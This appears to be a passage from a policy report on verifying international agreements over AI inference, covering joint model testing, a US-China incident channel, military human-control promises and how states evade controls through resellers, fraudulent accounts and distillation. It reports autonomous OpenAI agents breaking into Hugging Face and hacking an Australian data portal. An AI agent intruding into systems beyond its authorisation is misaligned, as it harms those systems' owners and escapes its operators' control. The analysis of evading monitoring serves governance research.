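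In the cybersecurity tests, which the UK led, the instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of trouble with the test machine appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. These faults matter more for a certificate than for research. Failure on a test of dangerous abilities counts as evidence of safety, so such faults make a model look safer than it is.

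The results also go out of date quickly. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million improved performance very little, but Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for stronger models. It did not hold in AISI's later cyber tests, which found large gains up to 50 million tokens.

The published results can't be used as certificates because the report calls the models "Model A" and "Model B". Seah and colleagues state that the exercise aimed to improve methods and that the scores were not the main focus. It is stronger evidence that nine institutes can work out common procedures than that any of them can vouch for a product.

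It is also less clear that all of them could repeat a test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's documented role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so money doesn't fully explain this division of work, and the records don't show whether either institute wanted a larger role. Still, a regulator that has never run a test is poorly placed to challenge someone else's result. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the work to lead.

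Even the British institute depends on another government for access to models. In September 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold unreleased models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. It reversed the decision in October, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing would resume. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A recognition agreement would need to guarantee access, or one party could block another's assessor by telling a few companies to withhold their models.

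The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have so far joined neither of two wider efforts. In September, Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called for an international institution that could set standards and enable verification (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The Paris call of November 2026 promises a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes as voluntary.

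### Borrowing from finance, medicine and aviation

Governments already supervise one another in other fields. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, sends experts from member countries to review another member's laws and how well its authorities apply them. The United States and China are both members. FATF reviewers judge a country's system and leave individual transactions to its banks and regulators. This approach suits inference, since no foreign team could follow billions of queries. A team reviewing a country's AI controls could ask to see the regulator's inspection files, the certificates it had withdrawn and the cases in which it had punished an operator.

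The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report whose co-leads work at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge, is a rough version of such a review. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information and leaving out military AI. Most countries had set up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed. FATF-style visits would go deeper, but they would still mostly reveal weak regulators, and a government with excellent laws could pass while running a secret cluster in a defence ministry.

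Once a drug is in use, doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to national centres, which pool the reports in a World Health Organization database. Pooling reports of AI failures could likewise help countries detect rare faults. If a filter fails dangerously once in 10 million answers and each of ten countries sees 2 million relevant answers a month, a single country would expect one case every five months, while the ten together would expect two a month. But AI failures may be harder to collect reports on, because a person who has obtained help with a weapon, or a government using a forbidden model, does not want anyone to know, whereas a patient with a side effect usually does.

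Aviation has a useful way to handle an event on which several governments have a claim. Under the Chicago Convention's rules, the state where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built it may each send a representative. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Under similar rules, all four governments could take part in investigating an accident in the earlier example, where a German firm queries a Chinese company's model on American-designed chips in Malaysia. They would first have to agree where the accident happened, since the chips might be in Malaysia and the damage in Germany.

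Investigators would also need logs equivalent to a flight recorder's, and the operator holds those. A harmful answer is easier to hide than a crash because it may leave no sign of where it came from. The rules also can't force the lead state to publish what it finds. China had still not released a final report three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022. The convention doesn't apply to military aircraft, so copying it would leave the same gap as a military exemption in the sample rule.

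### How inference differs from fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends foreign inspectors into facilities to look for cheating by the states that own them, which none of these systems does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar International AI Agency, which would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI with its members. The agency would look at individual companies and data centres. Belfield contrasts it with an earlier proposal for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as FATF and the aviation and shipping bodies broadly do, but sees the two designs as ends of a spectrum.

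The agency would grow in stages. Safety institutes would test models and share their methods, governments would turn those methods into common standards at AI summits, and monitors would first check simple things, such as whether companies had published the policies they promised. Data centre inspections would come last. Belfield notes that the nuclear agency also started small, with safeguards only for research reactors and small power reactors.

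Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor the development of advanced AI models much as they monitor uranium enrichment, because it takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. For training, this is a good reply to critics who object that AI is software and leaves nothing to inspect. Belfield expects inspectors to deal with five to ten companies and a few big jumps in capability, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers could spread training across many sites. The case is weaker for inference, which already runs on many sites, all day, for millions of customers.

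Nuclear material also has physical properties that help inspectors. They can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measurement, find traces of enrichment with a swab years later, and detect stolen plutonium because it is missing from someone's stock. Chips and models lack these properties. A chip can answer a permitted query and a forbidden one within the same second, and it keeps no trace of last month's queries once the operator has deleted the logs. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the inspectors' count doesn't change.

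Chips are more like fissile material than models are, because inspectors can count them and a state can't copy them. But confirming that every chip is in place doesn't show how the chips have been used. For that, inspectors would need instruments running during the computation, which is feasible at the largest data centres but far too expensive at every site with a few servers. At smaller sites, a foreign government would have to rely on the host country's regulator, and on whatever a team of visiting peers could find out about how well that regulator did its job.

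## Sharing incident warnings and making limited promises

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. An American official has also described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. These steps are relevant to inference because the incidents mostly come from models in use, and a promise about military decisions concerns how an army uses a model's output. But none of them restricts inference or lets either side check what the other runs, and the two countries are a long way from admitting each other's inspectors to a data centre.

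### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point. President Trump met Xi in Beijing the following month. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work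 with China to promote AI governance*). Washington published no matching statement, but the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. A day later Bessent told an American broadcaster that the two sides had already agreed to open an "incident line", according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue and placed it under the existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

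The firmest commitment came on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, when both governments published statements. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described much the same outcome and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese ministry still called it AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

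On 10 November Bessent said the next talks would cover methods of testing models and a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The talks were scheduled for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by early December there was no public sign that they had taken place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the news from that meeting concerned military decisions. As far as is publicly known, the two sides still have not agreed on what counts as an incident, and neither has named a contact for the channel.

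### What a dedicated channel would add

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Neither suits an AI incident, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after the Beijing summit. The people who answer these lines can't judge what a technical report means, and the two governments have no shared procedure for such a report. A call on the defence link also needs 48 hours' notice.

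Political disputes have also made the older hotlines unreliable. Chinese officials did not answer hotline calls after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which left the defence link practically unusable.

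Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the new channel for incident warnings and to use it regularly for minor exchanges, so that a call during an emergency would not seem unusual. Each government would decide for itself whether to send a warning. The channel would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as accidents, criminal misuse and models stolen by third parties. The governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, and neither would use this one to argue over blame.

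Under this design, a government could stay silent about its worst accident without breaking any promise. Karson and Koh accept this significant weakness because a voluntary channel requires little of each side, and because China has previously sought concessions in return for joining such arrangements. If both governments think they need the warnings, neither can demand much from the other for agreeing to exchange them.

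### The Hugging Face intrusion, step by step

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in July 2026, 700 autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open models. American officials had no obvious reason to call their Chinese counterparts, since both companies are American, but Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. Suppose that, a few hours into the intrusion, American officials could not rule out that the agents had altered some of those models.

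They would have to decide whether this was an incident. Karson and Koh define one as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A break-in at one company might not qualify, and nobody could measure the damage for days. A trigger based on control would be easier to apply. It would be met if the operator couldn't stop the system or if the system had reached computers in another country. OpenAI would know within minutes whether its agents had obeyed an order to stop.

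A government must learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. No US federal law requires developers to report incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body, has voluntary agreements with the large developers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by The Straits Times, considers the absence of private companies a gap in the American proposal. Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start work on the channel anyway because AI is advancing quickly.

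The warning then needs a contact point. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side with technical support from CAISI, and that the Chinese foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. A report would pass from OpenAI to CAISI, then to the State Department, the Chinese ministry and finally the regulator's engineers. If each handover took half an hour, the report would reach the engineers in two hours. In that time, 700 agents could do 1,400 agent-hours of work. Over the defence link's 48 hours, they could do 33,600 agent-hours, or nearly four years of continuous work by a single agent.

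The first message should be short enough to send before anyone understands the whole event. Karson and Koh recommend building a standard form from existing ones, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. For the Hugging Face case it might contain:

- when the intrusion began and when the operator noticed it
- the kind of system and the number of agents
- the network addresses the agents were using, and the systems they had reached
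- whether the operator had stopped them
- what the sender did not yet know
- the name of an engineer who could answer questions.

Negotiators would probably argue longest about whether to disclose the software flaw the agents had used. Chinese engineers would need the details to protect their own systems, but the same details would help a Chinese intelligence agency break into American ones. The sender could first share only the traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses and fingerprints of altered files, and withhold the method until the flaw was fixed.

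Chinese officials who received the message would have to confirm that it came from the US government, which is easy if the two sides have exchanged signing keys in advance or can call back on a known number. Checking whether the message is true is much harder, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack might well report an accident to delay the response.

Suppose Chinese officials think at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. The United States would send a warning in 90% of accidents, but also in 60% of attacks, as a trick. The chance that a warning describes a real accident is then:

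0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

That estimate is hardly better than the officials' first guess. Suppose the warning also says that the agents will stop within the hour, and they do. An attacker would seldom give up an operation to make a lie convincing. If only 10% of attacks would produce such a message followed by a real stop, and 90% of accidents would, the probability that the intrusion was an accident rises to 90%. But if the operator has lost control of its agents, the intrusion will continue after the promise, and an honest warning will look false.

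OpenAI could also hash its agents' logs immediately and let the State Department send the hashes with the warning, so that any later changes to the logs would be detectable. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers could search their own network records for the listed addresses.

The recipient should reply within an agreed time and say whether it sees the same activity. It should also make clear that acknowledging a message does not mean accepting its account of events. If no reply comes, the sender needs to know whether the line has failed or the other side has chosen not to answer, as it apparently did in 1999. A monthly test call would help, because officials who had got through the week before could rule out most technical faults.

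Updates would follow until the operator had contained the agents, and later an account of the cause. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used an open model from China, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A state that requires strict filters may also need a quick way to exempt people under attack.

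It would be more dangerous if the agents broke into Chinese infrastructure. This is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Karson and Koh's rule that hostile acts by a state should be handled elsewhere is little help in the first hours, when nobody knows whether the act is hostile. The channel would have to accept reports of unexplained events and classify them later.

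### The Shenzhen promise on military decisions

Describing the Shenzhen understanding in a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule covers every military decision AI makes, down to a drone's choice of route, but the second covers only major actions.

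VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry used similar general language and named no limits on military systems. China has therefore publicly endorsed the principle of human control, but not the rule that Bessent described.

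As a rule on use, it leaves almost every important term undefined. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained what makes an operation "major" or how much a human has to do. A cyberattack by thousands of agents might do more damage than an air raid without anyone calling it a military operation. Missile defences that fire automatically because a person would be too slow would break the first of Bessent's rules, but perhaps not the second.

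"Involved" may be the weakest word. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, one signature could cover a thousand targets that a model had chosen. But an officer who had to confirm 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than 29 seconds for each, and would probably accept nearly all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

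An outsider could hardly check either version. The model gives the same answer on the same chips whether an officer studies it or a program passes it straight to a weapon. Re-execution could at best show that a declared model recommended a target, but it could not show what happened next. A rival can see the strike but not how it was decided. The records that might show whether an officer made the decision belong to the armed forces under suspicion, which could add an officer's name afterwards.

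Hardware could make the promise slightly more concrete. A military might use software that sends no order without a signature from an officer's personal key, and attestation could show that this software was running. But the officer could leave the key plugged in, or a commander could have a script approve everything. The inspected state would also have to let a rival examine its weapons control systems, which neither government is likely to allow.

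More realistically, each side could publish its orders to its own forces on which decisions need a human, what rank that person must hold and what information they must have. Outsiders could then see whether the two sides' orders meant the same thing, though not whether anyone obeyed them in a war.

### Comparison with the nuclear statement and the UN decision

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was no easier to verify, but it was a better promise in other respects. It covered one decision, which very few people in either country can make. The White House included the statement in its written account of the Lima meeting. Neither government had much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither had much to gain by cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the statement as two parallel policies. In their account, the leaders negotiated when and where to announce the policies,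 but neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

The same description fits ordinary military decisions less well. An army that responds faster than its enemy may win, and Liao says that China's armed forces have sought to use AI for that purpose. A commander who suspects that the other side has removed humans from its decisions has a strong reason to do the same.

On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reports that the agreement follows 13 years of discussion and gives experts two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement,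 and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

| | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | UN decision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and China | United States and China | Governments at a UN arms conference |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions | Autonomous weapons |
| Form | Written account of a leaders' meeting | One American official's interview; China has confirmed only the general principle | Agreement to draft rules within two years |
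| Duty today | Political promise | Political promise, with disputed scope | None until states adopt the rules |
| Means of checking | None | None published | Not yet drafted |

The UN process may supply definitions that the Shenzhen understanding lacks, since drafters will have to say what an autonomous weapon is and what a human must do. Those definitions could still miss much of the military use of inference, because a model that plans a campaign or ranks targets for an officer is not itself a weapon. China has said it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with its US dialogue alongside (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). That position allows Beijing to support the drafting in Geneva while saying little about what it promised in Shenzhen.

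### Do small steps build trust?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the two governments don't need to trust each other to start an incident channel. They only have to recognise that they share some weaknesses. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and propose a dialogue without negotiation, in which experts would share their ways of testing models and reducing risks, and each country would adopt what it found useful. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the parties had gained some confidence in each other.

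This makes some sense, because a country that tests its models for fear of an accident has no reason to stop when its rival cheats. The exchanges could also lay the groundwork for a later agreement on inference, including a common form for reports and engineers on both sides who know each other. If the channel had a regular test call, each government would know after a year how often the other had answered and whether its technical reports had turned out to be true.

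But that evidence comes from situations in which states lose little by being honest. A state that answers every test call may still hide an accident at a military site, and sharing a method for testing models doesn't show which models a state runs in secret. Harjani thinks the two governments could easily set up the channel, but he doubts they will use it effectively and expects little change in the competition between them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

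The public record also gives little evidence that one step leads to the next. The 2024 nuclear statement was followed by a change of administration and about eighteen months without further official progress. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote on the day he received Xi at the White House that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A warning channel is worth having even if no further agreement follows, because it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it is weak evidence that the two governments are moving towards binding controls.

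### Who would carry the promises out

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the difficulty. In both countries, authority and understanding of advanced models belong to different officials, and those with authority lack the means to evaluate a model. As a result, leaders can endorse a dialogue that no one is able to turn into a working process.

CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other civilian body in the US government, but it has no control over their release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of the trade talks he was already running, although he has a small staff and the Treasury has little background in AI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry can negotiate but can't direct the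 regulator, the security services or the army. China's AI Safety and Development Association, the nearest equivalent to a national safety institute, is a network that does no testing itself, though its members test models.

Accounts of the 2024 Geneva talks between the United States and China differ on whom the United States sent. MacCarthy and Schonander say that it sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society says that the American team also consisted of generalists. On either account, a useful delegation would need both engineers and officials senior enough to commit their government.

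Events since May fit this argument fairly well. After the Beijing summit, Bessent expected talks on the protocol within four to eight weeks, but the first dialogue did not take place for about eighteen. The memorandum between the two armed forces was still unfinished in early December, although their working group on crisis communications had met on 2 and 3 November. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) links the slow progress to differing views within the US administration, which more experts would not resolve. Washington also managed to write and issue its rule on rented chips in November, despite signs of internal division. Weak capacity is a better explanation for unsettled technical details, such as the definition of an incident, than for leaders' avoidance of commitments that would require them to give something up.

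Placing the dialogue within the trade consultations, under Bessent and He Lifeng, creates a further risk. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, and if the trade truce lapses in January, the same two officials will be handling both the tariff dispute and the talks on AI incidents. Karson and Koh wanted diplomats and technical agencies to run the channel so that it could survive a quarrel.

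## What a hostile state can do as operator, user or copier

A government that wants to break an agreement on inference can run a forbidden model in its own data centres, use another country's models through accounts that hide who is asking, or obtain a copy of a model and run it where nobody is checking. A control that works against one of these methods may be useless against the others. For example, identity checks might stop a foreign agency from opening an account, but they can't stop a government from running a model on its own computers.

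### How the twenty controls fare against a state

Ansari rated each of the twenty inference controls against four kinds of adversary: a model's developer, its deployer, its user, and a "fine-tuner" who retrains a finished model to change how it behaves. Each comes in three strengths, and the strongest has the resources of a state. Counting the ratings for a state in the last three roles gives:

| The state acts as | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
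|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| User | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

No control is adequate against a state that runs its own inference, mainly because most of the twenty controls are carried out by a commercial platform. Amazon can count a customer's tokens, filter the answers and suspend the account because every request passes through Amazon's machines. A government that runs its own copy of a model on its own chips sends no requests to Amazon. It could install similar software itself, but it could also switch the software off or edit the records.

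The three controls rated partial are attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. Attestation and signatures rely on secret keys, which a state could compromise only with a serious effort. Ansari thinks rate limits remain partly effective because a deployer that wants to reach commercial scale still has to use someone else's platform.

Controls work better against a state that acts as a user, because it is on the provider's platform. Ansari rates token counts, separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens, and signed tool calls as adequate against such a state. Ansari rates identity checks, geographic limits, and energy metering, which no vendor offers, as inadequate. Identity checks and geographic limits are the controls meant to keep a foreign state out, so this is a problem for anyone relying on a provider to do that. Against a user with few resources, Ansari rates thirteen controls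 as adequate, including identity checks and geographic limits.

### Whether the ratings follow from their assumptions

Some of the ratings look too generous. A ministry that wants to run cyberattacks doesn't need commercial scale, so it would never reach the platform's rate limits. The protection from signed tool calls depends on who holds the signing keys. A ministry would struggle to forge records if it hosted an American company's model and the company kept the keys in the United States, but if it ran its own model, it would hold the keys and could sign false records. Attestation has the same weakness when the state controls the chip maker.

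Token counts are adequate against a state user only if identity checks work. If the checks fail, a provider can count each account's tokens perfectly and still be unable to tell that a thousand accounts belong to one ministry.

Other ratings look too harsh. Ansari sets out to rate attestation and hardware certificates for each output as if vendors already sold them, but then marks the certificates down against a state because no vendor does. Ansari marks down mathematical proofs of inference for the same reason. But a proof does not require trust in the operator or its hardware, and Solberg's November results cut the price of spot checks to a few hundred dollars. Proofs now deserve at least a partial rating for work that a state declares.

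Two sets of ratings also make little sense. A stronger adversary can do anything a weaker one can, so a control should never be rated better against the stronger one. Yet attestation is rated partial against a weak deployer, adequate against a stronger one, and partial again against a state. Token accounting goes from inadequate to partial and back to inadequate.

The main finding still holds, because no correction would make any of the twenty controls adequate against a state deployer. How many are rated partial depends on whose model and chips the state uses. But the twenty do not include re-execution by inspectors, network taps at the edge of a site or whistleblower programmes. Ansari's result therefore shows that states cannot base a treaty on the controls that companies sell or may soon sell, but not whether they could base one on purpose-made equipment.

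### The state as operator

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that states could build: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors combined with re-execution, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent, and a complete version of any one could in principle verify an agreement alone.

A state operator has three advantages that an ordinary company lacks. It controls who enters the building, it has power over the staff and their families, and it may make its own chips. A rough judgement of how each layer would hold up is:

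| Layer | State controls the building | State controls the staff | State makes the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Weak, since attackers can reach the hardware | Little affected | Fails unless inspectors can verify the design and the keys |
| Network taps | Survive in enclosures that inspectors have sealed | Little affected | Mostly survive |
| Sensors and re-execution | Survive with sealed sensors and a trusted cluster | Little affected | Survive if inspectors test the chips themselves |
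| Whistleblowers | Survive if staff can meet inspectors elsewhere | Weak | Survive, with factory workers as extra sources |
| Interviews | Survive if held elsewhere | Weak | Survive |
| Intelligence | Survives | Weaker, with fewer people to recruit | Survives, but has to cover the factories too |

A state that controls the building can do the most damage to security features in chips, because the known physical attacks on them need access to the machine. Taps and sensors are separate devices that inspectors could seal and watch, and Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing chips. The state could still delay inspectors at the gate, but it could not change hashes they had already received, so a delay would mostly help it hide equipment and new work.

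Power over the staff makes whistleblowers and interviews unreliable without touching the machines. Intelligence services lose some potential informants but can still intercept messages.

A state that makes its own chips could distort compute accounting by understating their speed. Suppose it declares that a new chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, when the chip can perform 1,250 trillion. A site with 10,000 of them would have a quarter more capacity than inspectors believed, equivalent to 2,500 extra chips at the declared speed. To detect this, inspectors would have to pick chips at random and measure their top speed, using software they had written or at least examined.

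The layers are also less independent when the violator is a state, because chips, taps and sensors are all in the same building, and whistleblowers and interviewees are subject to the same police. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 98% of the time (1 − 0.5^6). If each of those two groups succeeded or failed together, with intelligence as a third independent source, the chance would fall to 88% (1 − 0.5^3).

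For now the chance of detection would be lower still, because Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. That leaves people and intelligence, which together give a 75% chance on the same assumption that each has an even chance. Nobody has measured that even chance, and it is probably too high for a small secret job.

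### The state as user

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. The most detailed public account of how Chinese companies use them anyway is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation. It describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass customers' queries to American models through other accounts. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

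The restrictions apparently don't make access more expensive. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the resellers charge a fraction of the official price and help customers avoid both Chinese and American controls.

Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an office worker asking ten questions every working day would reach in a little over three months. At the 50 requests a minute that Anthropic's entry tier allowed in May 2026, a program could reach it in under 15 minutes. Use must have varied widely between accounts, but the average shows why a cap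 on each account does little against someone who has thousands of them.

Providers can look for patterns instead. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and accounts that act together. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to do this, and the agencies do not say who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

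Nearly all these signs depend on volume. They can help find a company that is collecting training data, but would probably miss an intelligence service that wanted a few hundred answers about one target. Even a fairly heavy user might escape notice. The agencies say the Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens. Five billion tokens would cover 100 of AISI's longest attempts at a cyber task, at 50 million tokens each, so a state with access to the same resellers could do a lot of hacking through them.

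Regional restrictions give a provider a clear reason to close an account, and they force large users to keep finding new accounts. This may delay those users only briefly, since SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. The restrictions also leave the provider unable to tell a student in Shanghai from a military institute, because both have to go through the same resellers to use Claude.

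An agreement could help here if the user's government were willing. China could close resellers on its territory or identify the company that had paid for a group of accounts, neither of which an American provider can do. That would work against companies and criminals, but if the customer were a Chinese ministry, Washington would be asking the Chinese government to report its own activity.

### The state as copier

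A user who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and this is uncontroversial. The three agencies object to companies distilling a competitor's model on a large scale and against its terms of use.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying from American models. The agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier and form the core of the companies' development strategy. They list the models allegedly copied from and allege, for example, that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

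Some independent evidence supports the accusation, but much of the evidence comes from the companies that say they are victims. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026)).

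The details of distillation claims are not always reliable. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after the first release of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the dates wrong. An outsider would need the providers' logs to check, and the providers have an interest in the result.

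The evidence against the Chinese state is weaker than the evidence against the companies. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that political leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct.

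Other evidence points more strongly to official interest. According to TechRadar, a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that supplied part of the material, says that some published Chinese work deals with avoiding detection, and that many of its authors have links to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

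China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). It also said that distillation is common practice worldwide, including among American companies, and accused Washington of double standards. This defence does not fit very well with the denial, because companies that did nothing would not need it. But it raises a fair question about where acceptable use ends, since the agencies themselves accept distillation as a legitimate technique.

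A distillation campaign could pass every check that an agreement on inference applies at the site where the campaign takes place. An approved American model answers the queries in a declared American data centre, the records are genuine, the fingerprint is correct, and re-execution gives the same answers. The only problem is that the customer is collecting the answers to train another model. The campaign also needs very little computing. On the earlier estimate, a cluster at the American rental threshold could generate five billion tokens in about 45 minutes.

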